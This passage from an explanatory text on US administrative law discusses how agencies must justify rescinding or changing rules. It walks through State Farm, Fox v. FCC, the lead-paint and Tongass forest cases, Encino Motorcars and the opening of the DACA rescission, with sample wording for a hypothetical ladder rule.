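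The manufacturers' preference for belts did not excuse the omission. White wrote in the opinion, available on FindLaw, that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag" for nearly a decade and had lost. He reasoned that the act was meant to push manufacturers toward better designs, so NHTSA could not revoke a standard that existing technology could meet merely because they had picked an ineffective belt. If the Court had decided otherwise, an industry with a choice of ways to comply could have defeated a rule by choosing the least effective one.

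In court, lawyers for the industry and the government offered several objections to an airbag requirement, including problems in small cars and the likely public reaction. The Court would not consider them because NHTSA had not given those reasons itself. The department also argued that an airbags-only rule might have required a new round of notice and comment, and that manufacturers would meanwhile have wasted money on belts that did not work. White answered in a footnote that NHTSA could have suspended or postponed the requirement while it studied an airbag mandate. It could not revoke the requirement without considering that alternative first.

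An agency can therefore suspend a doubtful rule to stop its costs while it works out what to do, but suspension will not protect an agency that does not intend to fix the rule. *Turning Square Corners* (Vester, 2025) describes a 1984 case in which NHTSA had indefinitely suspended a program that graded tires for tread wear, because manufacturers were assigning grades inconsistently. NHTSA had already drafted a solution to the main problems but never proposed it. The D.C. Circuit struck down the suspension because NHTSA had not considered keeping the program and correcting its faults.

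NHTSA did somewhat better in *State Farm* on nondetachable belts, since it at least mentioned them. In 1978 General Motors had persuaded it to allow a continuous belt, which unspools enough slack for the occupant to climb out after a crash. But in 1981 NHTSA grouped this belt with the interlock and other "use-compelling features" and rejected the whole category. It said that many people had an irrational fear of being trapped, and that the public might react as badly as it had to the interlock.

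The Court found neither reason adequate for the continuous belt. In 1978 NHTSA had been satisfied that the spool release would not cause serious problems for people getting out of the car, and it had not explained why it now thought otherwise. It also had not explained why people would resent the belt as much as the interlock, which, unlike the belt, could stop them from starting the car. An agency may reject several alternatives together, but its reasons have to apply to each of them.

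### When the agency is unsure whether the rule works

The harder part of the case concerned detachable belts. NHTSA calculated that seatbelt use would have to rise by 13 percentage points, from 11% to 24%, for the benefits of the standard to justify its cost. It said it could not reliably predict a rise of even 5 points. It could not tell whether the increase would be close to zero or nearer to 5 or 10 points, and it did not claim that the belts would have no effect.

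The only field evidence came from two models that manufacturers had already sold with automatic belts. The footnotes to White's opinion give these figures:

| Cars with automatic belts | Number sold | Ignition interlock | Use of ordinary belts in the same model | Use of automatic belts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Rabbit, 1975–80 | about 350,000 | yes | 34% | 84% |
| Chevrolet Chevette, 1978–79 | 8,000 | yes | 34% | 72% |
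| Chevrolet Chevette, 1980 | 13,000 | no | 31% | 70% |

NHTSA did not think these numbers showed what would happen if every car had automatic belts. It said the interlock had discouraged people from detaching the belts and the buyers were not typical motorists. The figures partly support this. Even with ordinary belts, drivers of these models buckled up about three times as often as the national average. But use was almost as high in the 1980 Chevettes, which had no interlock. The smallest gain in the table is 38 points, and the standard would have covered its cost if roughly a third of that gain had carried over to the general public.

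White left it to NHTSA, as the expert body, to decide how far the field studies applied to other drivers. But setting the studies aside showed only that there was no reliable real-world evidence of a large increase in belt use, not that the increase would be small. NHTSA still had to reason from what it did know, and the majority thought it had overlooked an important difference between the two kinds of belt. People must fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, while an automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it and works again once someone reattaches it. So the inertia that stops many people from using ordinary belts would lead many to leave automatic ones attached.

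NHTSA's own surveys found that between 20% and 50% of motorists wore seatbelts at least some of the time. Most of those who did not wear them had forgotten or found them a nuisance, and had no objection in principle. In another survey, 38% of people said they would welcome automatic belts and another 25% said they would tolerate them. NHTSA did not discuss these attitude surveys in explaining the rescission. White thought they gave grounds to expect that occasional users would wear seatbelts much more often. He left NHTSA to decide whether they would, but required it to address the question.

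The two courts disagreed about how much evidence NHTSA needed. The D.C. Circuit found "not one iota of evidence" that the standard would fail to raise seat belt use by 13 points, and it wanted NHTSA to support that conclusion with evidence or a logical argument. It reasoned that an agency could not adopt a rule simply because it was unsure that the status quo was any better, so it should not be able to abolish one for a similar reason. The Supreme Court accepted that the available data often fail to settle a question and that an agency may then have to use its judgment. It held that a rescission would not be arbitrary merely because no evidence directly supported it.

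Besides explaining its doubts, however, an agency should generally explain why it is rescinding the rule without first looking for more evidence. In this case, the D.C. Circuit had pointed to some obvious ways to gather it, such as surveys or trials with prototype belts. NHTSA had already postponed the standard by a year and could have delayed it again to carry them out.

Without the requirement to justify not seeking more evidence, an agency that disliked a rule could decline to study the rule's effects and then cite the lack of studies as its reason for repeal. The requirement is fairly modest, since an agency might reasonably say that a study would take years, that it would cost more than it was worth, or that nobody could test the rule without bringing it into force. The word "generally" in White's opinion suggests that an agency need not address the point in every case, although leaving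 it out would be unwise.

The Court treated NHTSA's argument about cost in the same way. White agreed that the agency was right to weigh costs against benefits. But NHTSA had assumed the benefits would be negligible when it called the costs unreasonable and predicted public resentment. If it revised its estimate of belt use, it would have to reconsider both conclusions. White also noted that Congress had intended safety to be the "pre-eminent factor" under the act.

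### Rehnquist's partial dissent

Rehnquist and the three justices who joined him agreed with the majority about airbags and the continuous belt, because the standard had expressly approved both. The Court divided five to four over detachable belts.

Rehnquist thought NHTSA's explanation was "by no means a model" but good enough. The Rabbit and Chevette buyers had chosen cars with automatic belts, and he considered it reasonable to conclude that their behavior was weak evidence of how people would act if they got the belts whether they wanted them or not. NHTSA had acknowledged that belt use would probably rise somewhat, but judged that the rise would be too small to justify the cost. Rehnquist thought this reasoning showed the rational connection between facts and choice that the law requires. He also noted that NHTSA had promised to promote seatbelts through public education, to work with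 manufacturers on making automatic protection available, and to consider regulating again if those efforts failed.

He then acknowledged that NHTSA's new view seemed related to the election of a president from another party, which he considered a legitimate reason to weigh public resistance and uncertain benefits differently. But a new administration must stay within the limits Congress has set, and he added in a footnote that it may not refuse to enforce laws it dislikes or ignore statutory standards.

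The majority did not reject this view of elections, and nothing in its reasoning prevents a new administration from giving more weight to cost. The justices disagreed about how much explanation a court should demand when an agency makes a forecast. Rehnquist had a fair point that NHTSA did make one, and that judges who keep asking for more detail may end up making the forecast themselves. But the majority had the better argument on this record. NHTSA was right that a detached belt works like an ordinary one, but that does not show how many people would detach theirs, and the estimate of benefits depended on that number. In *Fox*, the Court later made clear that *State Farm* does not require better reasons for a change of policy than for a new policy.

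### Which alternatives an agency must consider

White wrote that an agency need not consider every policy alternative, quoting an earlier decision that it need not discuss every "device and thought conceivable by the mind of man". But NHTSA had to consider airbags because they were "a technological alternative within the ambit of the existing Standard", and because it had itself found them effective and worth their cost. The Supreme Court applied the same reasoning in *Regents*, where the government had ended both protection from deportation and the benefits that came with it, although its legal objection concerned only the benefits.

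Lower courts have extended the duty well beyond rescissions. They require agencies to consider alternatives that are "significant and viable" or "reasonably obvious", which gives officials little help in deciding what to write. Deacon (2024) argues in *Responding to Alternatives* that such vague wording does harm. Judges are not experts in most of the subjects they review, and an option that looks sensible to a judge may be unworkable in practice. Agencies that fear losing in court may spend time on ideas they have no reason to pursue, which may delay useful rules or prevent them. One of his examples is a district court ruling against the federal mask requirement on public transport during the Covid-19 pandemic. The court faulted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention partly for not discussing testing, temperature checks and limits on passenger numbers, although the parties had apparently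 not briefed the issue.

Deacon would keep the core of *State Farm* but tie it to things a court can check without doing its own policy analysis. An agency that rescinds a program should have to explain why it is not keeping each independent part. A court would identify the parts from the reasons the agency gave when it adopted the program. His example is the regulation of internet providers, which has included limits on how they may treat traffic and a duty to disclose how they manage their networks. If the agency adopted the disclosure duty only to help enforce the limits, a good reason for repealing the limits also justifies repealing the duty. If the agency also said that disclosure helps consumers choose a provider, it has to explain separately why it no longer thinks so.

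This part of the duty exists because an agency has to justify each part of a program when it adopts it. If the agency later repeals the whole program without addressing one part, its original reasons for that part remain its official view and still support keeping it, as happened with airbags in 1981.

Deacon also thinks an agency should normally explain why it rejected the status quo, and should address any alternatives its statute makes relevant. In one case, the Treasury Department cut a foreign bank off from the American banking system over suspected money laundering. The statute also allowed the department to impose conditions on the bank's accounts, and a court held that it should have explained why conditions would not be enough.

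An agency would need to address other alternatives mainly if someone raised them, usually in comments on the proposal. Even then, it could ignore suggestions that were undeveloped or that addressed a nonexistent problem. It would have more reason to respond if the commenter supplied evidence, if the agency's own reasoning pointed toward the alternative, or if the alternative addressed a flaw the agency had admitted. If there were very many alternatives, it could discuss just a representative range. Deacon would rarely, if ever, let a court fault an agency for overlooking a seemingly attractive idea that nobody had suggested.

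He objects in particular to rulings that require an agency to consider "modifications" to a program it wants to end. When the Biden administration rescinded a policy that made asylum seekers wait in Mexico, the Fifth Circuit criticized the administration for not discussing changes to the policy instead, but did not specify which changes, so an official trying to satisfy such a ruling can only guess.

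Vester disagrees and defends closer review of policy reversals, including a duty to consider gradual measures that would do less harm to people who depend on the existing policy. Those people would include regulatory beneficiaries, whom a rule protects by placing duties on others. Courts once worried that industry had far more influence over agencies than these groups did. Vester shows that the D.C. Circuit of the 1970s and early 1980s often required agencies to consider options less disruptive to beneficiaries, even options that nobody had raised. It largely stopped doing so after *Chevron*. The Supreme Court had almost never used *State Farm* to overturn a change of policy before *Regents*, which lower courts have since applied widely.

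Deacon's limits seem sensible for a rule that goes through notice and comment. Anyone who wants the agency to repair the rule can propose how in a comment, with evidence, and the agency must respond if the proposal might affect its decision. The limits are harder to defend when an agency withdraws a policy by memorandum, since people who depend on the policy may have had no chance to suggest anything. Deacon concedes that his position is hardest to accept in such cases, but he thinks it tolerable because agencies can more easily change policies they made without public procedures, or because they acted in an emergency. That does little for people whom the withdrawal harms before the agency can change its mind.

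### What counts as an answer

An agency needs little explanation to lawfully reject an alternative it has considered. Deacon suggests that the agency should state the criteria it used and explain why its chosen course meets them better. It need not discuss every variation, and it may give one reason for rejecting a whole category. Where the statute allows, it may say that it stopped looking once it found a good enough policy. But a standard sentence saying that it considered and rejected the alternative is not enough.

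Courts usually defer to agencies at this stage. In a 2019 case about adding a citizenship question to the census, the Census Bureau had recommended using existing government records instead. The Secretary of Commerce replied that about 10% of the population had no such records, and that combining the question with records would be more accurate. The Supreme Court found his choice reasonable, though it ruled against the government on another ground.

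An agency that has thought about the alternatives can therefore meet the duty to consider them with little extra work. Someone drafting a rescission could start with the original rule and list each requirement beside the reason the agency gave for it. Where a reason still holds, the drafter needs to explain why the requirement should go anyway.

### The 1984 rule and the airbag mandate

Although the insurers won, the Supreme Court sent the matter back to NHTSA and accepted that the agency had enough reason to keep the requirement suspended in the meantime. In July 1984 Secretary of Transportation Elizabeth Dole issued a new rule much like the one from 1977. Manufacturers could again choose between airbags and automatic belts, detachable or not. They had to fit one or the other in 10% of cars built after September 1, 1986, and in growing shares after that, until the rule covered all cars built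 after September 1, 1989. During the phase-in, a car with an airbag or another non-belt device for the driver counted as one and a half cars toward the quota.

The rule also provided that the passive restraint requirement would lapse if states with at least two-thirds of the country's population passed satisfactory seatbelt laws by April 1, 1989. Dole regarded such laws as a cheap and effective way to save lives immediately, but only New York had one at the time.

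New York challenged the rule because it wanted airbags, non-detachable belts or both to be compulsory. It lost in the D.C. Circuit in 1986. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition* (1987), which urged the Supreme Court not to take the case, summarizes the reasons Dole had given. They covered much of what was missing in 1981:

- On an airbags-only rule, she estimated that airbags would add $320 to the price of a car and cost $800 to replace after a crash. They did not help when a car rolled over or another car struck it from behind. Some people feared that they would go off by accident, and she thought it would be easier to win those people over if they could buy a car with belts instead.
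- On non-detachable belts, she cited surveys suggesting that 10% to 20% of people might cut them. Each cut belt would leave later owners unprotected too, and since most cars have two or three owners, as many as half could lose their belts over ten years. The belts would also rule out a center front seat and make child seats harder to install.
- On detachable belts, she quoted the Supreme Court's point about inertia and now expected people to use them more than ordinary belts.

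The brief argues for one side, and Judge Abner Mikva, who had written the 1982 opinion against NHTSA, dissented from the 1986 ruling. Still, the outcome shows how limited the duty to explain is. The Supreme Court had faulted NHTSA for ignoring an airbags-only rule. A year later the department considered such a rule, gave reasons for rejecting it, and went on to win the 1986 case.

By March 1987 seatbelt laws covered about 70% of the population, more than the two-thirds required for repeal, but many of the laws may not have met the rule's criteria. The repeal condition was never met, and the requirement took full effect in 1989. NHTSA had twice declined to require airbags, but Congress eventually did so in the Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act of 1991. The act required them for the driver and front passenger in all new cars from the 1998 model year, and in light trucks a year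 later.

NHTSA has estimated that frontal airbags saved more than 50,000 lives in the United States between 1987 and 2017. That is about 1,600 a year, far below the 12,000 a year that the agency forecast in 1977 for airbags and automatic belts together. The difference is partly because old cars took many years to leave the road, and partly because most Americans now wear ordinary seatbelts, which few did when the argument began.

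## Admit the change and answer the earlier findings

An agency that has considered narrower changes and still wants to abandon its policy must explain the change in writing. It has to acknowledge that it is changing course, and it may also have to answer its own earlier findings. These requirements come from the Supreme Court's decision in *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009), a case about celebrities swearing at televised award shows.

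### How the FCC stopped tolerating single swearwords

Federal law forbids indecent language on radio and television, and Congress has told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to enforce the ban between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. The FCC first enforced the ban in 1975, against a radio station that had played George Carlin's "Filthy Words" at two in the afternoon. In the 12-minute comedy monologue, Carlin repeated seven swearwords. The Supreme Court upheld the FCC's decision 5–4 in *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), and two of the five justices in the majority noted that the case did not concern the isolated use of an offensive word.

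For the next quarter of a century, the FCC left isolated swearwords alone, as Judge Pooler recounted in the Second Circuit's *Fox Television Stations, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2007), which the Supreme Court later reviewed. In 1978 the FCC promised to keep strictly to *Pacifica*'s narrow holding, and it took no action against any broadcaster for indecency until 1987, when it widened its enforcement beyond Carlin's seven words. But for complaints about expletives alone, meaning swearwords that do not literally describe sex or excretion, it still required deliberate and repeated use. In 1993, for example, its staff excused a news announcer who had sworn once about his own mistake.

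The policy changed after complaints about the singer Bono, who used the F-word for emphasis while accepting a Golden Globe award on live television in January 2003. The FCC's enforcement staff rejected the complaints because the remark was fleeting and did not describe sex. In March 2004 the commissioners overruled their staff. They reasoned that the word always has a sexual connotation, that exempting single uses would probably lead to more of them, and that broadcasters could now easily bleep out one word. They acknowledged earlier rulings that had tolerated such remarks and declared them "no longer good law". But they did not penalize the network, because those rulings would have permitted the broadcast.

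The FCC then applied its new policy to two live shows that Fox had aired before the change. Cher used the F-word at the 2002 Billboard Music Awards, and Nicole Richie used it and one other swearword at the 2003 ceremony. About 2.5 million minors saw each broadcast. In 2006 the FCC found both indecent, again without a penalty. This time it was less candid about having changed its mind. It played down its earlier rulings as "staff letters and dicta" (remarks on which a decision does not depend) and argued that both broadcasts would have broken the old rules anyway.

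Fox and the other networks won in the Second Circuit. Under that court's precedents, an agency that reversed itself had to explain why its original reasons no longer settled the matter and why the new rule carried out the statute "as well as or better than the old rule". The FCC relied mainly on an analogy from *Pacifica*, where the Supreme Court compared switching off an indecent broadcast to running away after the first blow. The Second Circuit asked why the FCC had not treated a single expletive as a harmful blow for nearly thirty years. It also thought the theory would logically require banning every expletive, yet the FCC had just excused one in a live news interview. Judge Leval dissented, seeing "at most a difference of opinion between a court and an agency", as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2007) reported.

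### What the majority required

The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice Scalia wrote that an agency must ordinarily show that it knows it is changing position. It may not depart from a policy without saying so, or disregard rules that are still on the books.

The agency must also have good reasons for a new policy that the statute permits. It must believe that the new policy is better, but it need not convince a court that its reasons are better than the old ones. Scalia thought that a deliberate change is normally enough to show this belief, so the Second Circuit had asked for too much. He pointed out that the APA does not distinguish an agency's first decision from a later one that undoes it. *State Farm* does call for extra explanation when an agency rescinds a rule, but he read this as more explanation than is required when an agency never acted at all.

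Sometimes the agency must give a more detailed justification than it would for a brand-new policy. Scalia's two examples were a new policy that rests on factual findings contradicting the earlier ones, and an old policy that has created serious reliance interests. More detail is required in such cases because the agency must explain why it is disregarding facts and circumstances that lay behind the old policy or grew out of it, not merely because the policy changed.

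The majority's test thus lets an agency change its priorities, for example by giving cost more weight than it used to, but does not let it replace an inconvenient fact without saying so.

### Why the FCC passed

The FCC had clearly admitted the change in its Golden Globes order, and its refusal to impose penalties confirmed that it knew it was changing its policy. Scalia conceded that the FCC's later argument that Cher would have broken even the old rules "may not be entirely convincing", but he considered it an unnecessary detour. Other agencies should not count on the same leniency, because the FCC could rely on its earlier, clearer order.

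The Court found the FCC's reasons rational. If a swearword offends because of its sexual meaning, it makes little sense to require repetition only when the speaker uses it for emphasis. The new policy also fitted the agency's practice of judging broadcasts in context, and better bleeping technology had made compliance easier.

The FCC had no studies showing that a fleeting expletive harms children. Scalia distinguished this from *State Farm*, where the agency could readily have obtained the missing data. Nobody can run a multiyear study that exposes some children to indecent broadcasts and shields others from all indecency. He thought it enough to know that children copy what they see, and he called the prediction that an exemption would lead to more swearing "an exercise in logic rather than clairvoyance". An agency withdrawing a safety rule can seldom use this argument, because it can usually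 count injuries or test equipment.

In a part of the opinion that only four justices joined, Scalia noted that members of a House subcommittee had pressed the FCC hard at two hearings in early 2004, the second about three weeks before the Golden Globes order. He was rebutting the dissenters' view that courts should review independent commissions more strictly because they are sheltered from politics. He did not regard the pressure as a defect in the FCC's decision.

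The ruling settled only whether the FCC had explained itself. When the case went back to the Second Circuit, that court struck down the policy as unconstitutionally vague in *Abc Inc. v. Fed. Commc'ns Comm'n*. In 2012 the Supreme Court decided the case on the narrower ground that the broadcasters lacked fair notice of the new policy when they aired the shows.

### What Kennedy and Breyer would add

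Justice Kennedy cast the fifth vote for the FCC and joined Scalia's test, but he wrote separately to stress its requirement about earlier findings, that an agency may not ignore facts it found earlier just because they are now "inconvenient". His example was NHTSA's silence about airbags in *State Farm*. He also wanted the reasons for a change to rest on principles that are "rational, neutral", and consistent with the agency's proper understanding of its authority.

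More broadly, Kennedy agreed with the dissenters that an agency reversing an earlier determination must explain why it now rejects the considerations behind that determination. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2009) counted a majority of five justices for this view. The count is a useful warning to agencies, but it does not replace Scalia's test, which Kennedy also joined. Kennedy also thought the explanation would vary by case. New science or technology may give an agency plenty of data to explain a change, or circumstances may be so new that it has to guess, as it did the first time.

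Kennedy thought the FCC had no earlier factual findings to answer, because it had based its tolerance of single expletives on its reading of *Pacifica*, a reading it had since changed. He considered its explanation good enough, though not a model.

Justice Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, would have required the FCC to answer the question "Why did you change?" He imagined an official who tosses a coin to decide which side of the road people should drive on. This is rational at the outset, since either side is as good as the other, but it would be absurd to toss the coin again 25 years later and move everyone to the other side. Breyer denied that he was asking for a stricter standard of review, and he accepted that an agency's final answer may sometimes be that it now weighs the same considerations differently. But he would normally expect the agency to address the facts and the views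 about law and policy on which it based its earlier policy.

Breyer found two serious omissions in the FCC's explanation. First, the FCC had repeatedly said that it tolerated single expletives to stay clear of the constitutional limit it saw in *Pacifica*, but when it abandoned this position, it said only that *Pacifica* had left open the question of an occasional expletive. Breyer counted 28 words on the point, repeated in two orders. Scalia replied that the FCC had devoted more than 1,300 words to the First Amendment. Breyer answered that this discussion addressed a different argument, that changes in broadcasting had made all regulation of indecency unconstitutional.

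The other omission was the effect on local coverage, which the FCC did not discuss at all. Small local stations had told the FCC that equipment to delay and bleep live broadcasts could cost up to $100,000 to install and run for a year, while fines could reach $325,000. One manager had already stopped live coverage of most events with crowds. Scalia, writing for the four justices who joined this part of his opinion, thought the FCC did not need to discuss the effect because it had said it would consider the circumstances of each case before choosing a remedy.

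Breyer also challenged the FCC's fear that its old policy would let broadcasters air expletives all day, one at a time. The policy had been in force for 25 years, and the FCC did not claim that this had happened. Scalia suggested that broadcasters may have held back because the exemption had been confirmed mostly by staff rulings. Breyer's argument is stronger, although he was in dissent. The results of a long-standing rule are the obvious evidence of its effects, so an agency that relies on a prediction should at least say how the prediction compares with them.

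For most safety rules, the justices' disagreement matters less than it did in *Fox*. Agencies usually adopt these rules because they have found that a product or practice injures people and that the rule will help. If a withdrawal contradicts either finding, even the majority's test requires the agency to address it. Breyer's broader test would matter more when the agency had relied on something else, such as its reading of a statute or an arrangement with another agency.

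### A change of priorities: lead paint

Judges disagree about when an agency has contradicted a finding and when it has only changed its priorities. Two appeals court cases show the difference, because in both the agency reversed itself after an election without new evidence.

The first is the D.C. Circuit's *National Association of Home Builders v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2012). In 2008 the EPA issued a rule for contractors who renovate homes built before 1978, many of which contain lead paint. Contractors had to put up warning signs, cover the work area with plastic sheets and clean up the dust. Homeowners could opt out if they certified that no pregnant woman or child under six lived there. Most commenters on the opt-out opposed it, but the EPA decided that a rule without it would not be "an effective use of society's resources". In 2009, under a new president, the agency settled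 a lawsuit by agreeing to propose removing the opt-out, and it removed the opt-out in 2010.

The builders complained that the EPA had no new data and was merely going back over old arguments. Judge Merrick Garland agreed with them about the data but held that *Fox* permits an agency to look at the same facts and prefer a different policy. The EPA had not contradicted any earlier finding. It had said openly that it was eliminating the opt-out, and it gave reasons:

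- A family with young children might buy a house soon after a renovation.
- Children who visited might play in the dust.
- Dust from outdoor work could reach the neighbors. The agency estimated that removing the opt-out would protect 23,000 children under six in attached homes.
- Lead also harms older children and adults.

The EPA explained why it had changed its mind on one practical point. In 2008 it thought that a rule requiring sellers to disclose lead hazards would give later buyers some protection. In 2010 it noted that sellers had to disclose only the hazards they knew about, and did not have to mention a renovation or that they had opted out.

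Garland saw nothing improper in the change of administration and quoted Rehnquist's opinion in *State Farm* on that point. He also explained why agencies had lost the earlier cases that the builders cited. In one, from 2006, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had tried to gloss over its earlier decision instead of admitting that it was reversing it. The EPA was strengthening protection, but his reasoning would apply equally to an agency weakening it. An agency that had removed the opt-out could restore it by saying that it accepted the risk to visitors and neighbors and thought prevention too costly.

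### A contradicted finding: the Tongass forest

The Department of Agriculture lost the second case, the Ninth Circuit's *Organized Village of Kake v. USDA* (2015), because it had not been as frank about the harm. In January 2001 the department banned most road building and logging in the undeveloped parts of national forests. It estimated that in Alaska's Tongass, the largest national forest at 16.8 million acres, the ban would affect 182 jobs during a transition and might eliminate 431 more in the longer term. It still applied the ban there, with exceptions that allowed enough logging to meet about seven years of demand. It found that leaving the Tongass to its existing forest plan "would risk the loss of important roadless area values", such as clean water and wildlife habitat, and that even a partial exemption would do some damage.

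The administration changed a few days later. The new officials settled a lawsuit by Alaska by agreeing to propose an exemption for the Tongass, and they adopted one in December 2003. They used the 2001 environmental study and said the comments had raised no new issues. But they now concluded that the ban was unnecessary, because the same forest plan protected the Tongass well and the risk of losing its roadless values was "minor".

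Judge Hurwitz, writing for the majority, thought the department had met most of the *Fox* test. It had acknowledged the change, explained why the statutes allowed the new policy, and evidently believed the policy was better. He also accepted that it could give more weight to jobs than it had in 2001, even on an identical record. But the department had also relied on the forest plan, writing that the economic hardship outweighed the ecological benefits "because" the plan gave adequate protection. It had not explained why a plan it considered inadequate in 2001 was adequate two years later.

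The department's other reasons did not save the exemption. It said it was responding to public comments, but it had also said these contained nothing new. It hoped to reduce litigation, but Hurwitz remarked that it had at most "traded one lawsuit for another", since the exemption predictably led to this one and other lawsuits over the ban concerned other forests.

Five of the eleven judges disagreed. Judge Milan Smith thought both administrations had looked at the same facts and drawn different conclusions because they had different policies. He wrote that the department needed only one good reason and had given four, including timber demand and better road and utility connections. Judge Callahan complained that the majority had relied too heavily on the single word "minor". A year earlier, in the Ninth Circuit's *Organized Village of Kake v. USDA* (2014), two of three judges had upheld the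 exemption.

The dissenters had a point, because calling a risk "minor" is partly an estimate of the risk and partly a judgment about how much it matters. But the majority's reading fits the department's explanation better, because the department also wrote that the forest plan protected the Tongass well and relied on that claim to justify the exemption. The department could probably have won by writing that the exemption would damage some undeveloped areas and that it now considered the jobs more important. Officials may dislike publishing such a sentence because it says plainly what they are giving up, but the requirement is useful for the same reason to anyone who has to judge their decision.

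A practical way to tell the two cases apart is to ask whether the old and new statements can both be true. The lead-paint opt-out may have saved money and also left some children exposed, so the EPA could move from the first point to the second without contradicting itself. The forest plan could not both endanger the important values of the Tongass and protect them well, unless something had changed or the first finding was mistaken. The department had to say which, though it could have argued either even without new evidence.

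Words such as "adequate", "significant" and "safe" need particular care because they combine a fact with a judgment. In a 2010 case that Hurwitz cited, a federal agency had found that sea lions had a significant effect on fish populations and could therefore be killed. The agency had already found four times that comparable or greater threats to similar fish were not significant, and the Ninth Circuit required it to explain the difference. An agency can avoid this problem by stating its estimate in one sentence and saying in the next whether it finds the result acceptable.

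### Wording for a withdrawal

The invented sentences below return to the imaginary ladder standard. They assume that the agency adopted it in 2019 and required a wider base on extension ladders because it expected this to halve serious falls. Whether the passing sentences would succeed in a real case also depends on the statute and the evidence in the record.

| What the agency must do | Should pass | Should fail |
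|---|---|---|
| Admit the change | "In 2019 we required a wider base on extension ladders. We are withdrawing that requirement." | "This notice clarifies that manufacturers may choose the width of the base." |
| Give good reasons | "The wider base adds $40 to the price of a ladder. Roofers told us that they keep worn ladders longer to avoid paying it." | "We are acting in response to comments and recent litigation." |
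| Believe that the new policy is better | "We now think it better to let buyers decide whether to pay for a wider base." | "We still consider the 2019 standard the better policy, but we are withdrawing it." |
| Explain a new weighing of the same facts | "We still expect the wider base to prevent 300 serious injuries a year. We no longer think this justifies a cost of $90 million." | "The benefits of the wider base are minor, and its costs outweigh them." |
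| Answer a contradicted finding | "Laboratory trials led us to expect half as many serious falls. Hospital records show a drop of only 6%, because many crews remove the base to work in narrow spaces." | "Ordinary ladders already protect their users adequately." |

If the statute lets the agency weigh cost against safety, a judge would not ask whether preventing 300 injuries is worth the $90 million in the sentence that passes. The sentence that fails is close to the department's wording in the Tongass case. It gives no estimate to compare with the one from 2019, so a reader cannot tell whether the agency now expects the rule to prevent fewer injuries or cares less about preventing them.

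## Weigh what people built on the old policy

Under *Fox*, an agency must explain itself in more detail when it changes a policy that has created serious reliance interests. A reliance interest is a stake that people built up because they expected a policy to continue, such as a factory, a pay agreement or a half-finished degree. The Court only mentioned this requirement in *Fox*. It first applied it against an agency seven years later, in *Encino Motorcars*, and in *Regents* it set out what an agency must do about reliance before changing course.

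### Overtime at car dealerships

A service advisor at a car dealership meets customers, listens to their concerns about their cars and sells them repairs. Employers must pay most American workers extra for overtime, but in 1966 Congress exempted "any salesman, partsman, or mechanic primarily engaged in selling or servicing automobiles". Service advisors sell, but they do not sell cars, and they do not repair them either. The Department of Labor had trouble deciding whether the exemption covers them. Justice Kennedy's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, traces its positions over four decades:

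| Year | Must dealers pay service advisors overtime? | How the department announced it |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Yes | A regulation that gave its own reading of the statute, issued without public comment |
| 1978 | Not necessarily | An opinion letter, after several courts had rejected the 1970 reading |
| 1987 | No | Its handbook for field staff, with a promise to revise the regulation soon |
| 2008 | No | A proposed regulation that would finally have matched its practice |
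| 2011 | Yes | A final regulation that reversed the 2008 proposal |

By 2011 dealers had relied on the exemption for 33 years. They and their service advisors had negotiated pay assuming that overtime did not apply, and many advisors earned commissions on the repairs they sold. Kennedy thought dealers might have to make large changes to these arrangements under the new position. A dealer who did not adapt could also face substantial claims for unpaid overtime. Five current and former advisors at a Mercedes-Benz dealership near Los Angeles brought such a claim, saying they had to work eleven-hour days, five or more days a week.

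The department knew about the reliance, because in 2011 it noted a comment on the subject from the dealers' trade association and said it had "carefully considered" all the comments. But its explanation for the new policy amounted to saying that the statute "does not include such positions" and that it believed its reading was reasonable. It did not explain why Congress would exempt people who sell cars but not people who sell repairs. It also deleted the sentence in the 1970 regulation that named service advisors, which the government later told the Court was apparently a drafting mistake.

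Kennedy wrote for six justices that such a brief discussion might be enough in other circumstances, but not after decades of industry reliance. The Court therefore refused to give the regulation the deference *Chevron* would normally have required, and told the Ninth Circuit to interpret the statute for itself. The department had mentioned the dealers' reliance, but it lost because it had given almost no reason for abandoning the policy they relied on.

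Justice Ginsburg agreed, but wrote that the Court had not created a stricter test for policy changes. She doubted that reliance would have stopped the department from reissuing the rule with better reasons. Dealers who had followed the old guidance in good faith had a defense against claims for past overtime, and a separate exemption covered many employees who earned commissions. She noted that the trade association had mentioned reliance only in general terms, and she did not think an agency should have to discuss at length a point commenters had barely raised. Anyone who depends on a safeguard should therefore tell the agency what they have spent or changed because of it, and how withdrawing it would harm them.

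The department never got to try again. The Ninth Circuit sided with the service advisors a second time, and in 2018 the Supreme Court reversed it by five votes to four. Justice Thomas, who had already argued for this result in his 2016 dissent, wrote that a service advisor is a salesman engaged in servicing cars. The dealers therefore won on the words of the statute, and their reliance no longer mattered. Since *Loper Bright* ended *Chevron* deference, a court would probably go directly to what the statute means, and reliance matters more when the statute leaves the agency a choice.

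### How the government ended DACA

The government had such a choice in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), although the official who made the decision does not seem to have realized how wide it was. The case concerned Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had created in 2012 with a three-page memorandum. DACA was open to people under 31 who had come to the United States as children, had lived there since 2007 and had no serious criminal record. They also had to be in school, have finished high school or have served honorably in the military. DHS would put off deporting them for two years at a time, which the Court called forbearance. Under older regulations, anyone with this status could also apply for permission to work and become eligible for Social Security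 and Medicare. About 700,000 people enrolled.

In 2014 DHS announced a similar program for up to 4.3 million parents of American citizens and lawful permanent residents. Texas and 25 other states sued before the program began. The Fifth Circuit blocked it, mainly because the court thought immigration law did not allow DHS to make so many people eligible for work permits and benefits. The Supreme Court split evenly in 2016, which left that ruling in place.

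In September 2017 Attorney General Jeff Sessions advised DHS to rescind DACA because it had the same legal defects. Acting Secretary Elaine Duke did so the next day. In her memorandum, she recounted the litigation and Sessions's letter, then concluded, "taking into consideration" the court rulings and the letter, that DACA "should be terminated". She gave no other reason. DHS would accept no new applications. People whose protection expired within six months could renew it for another two years, and everyone else would lose it when their current term ran out.

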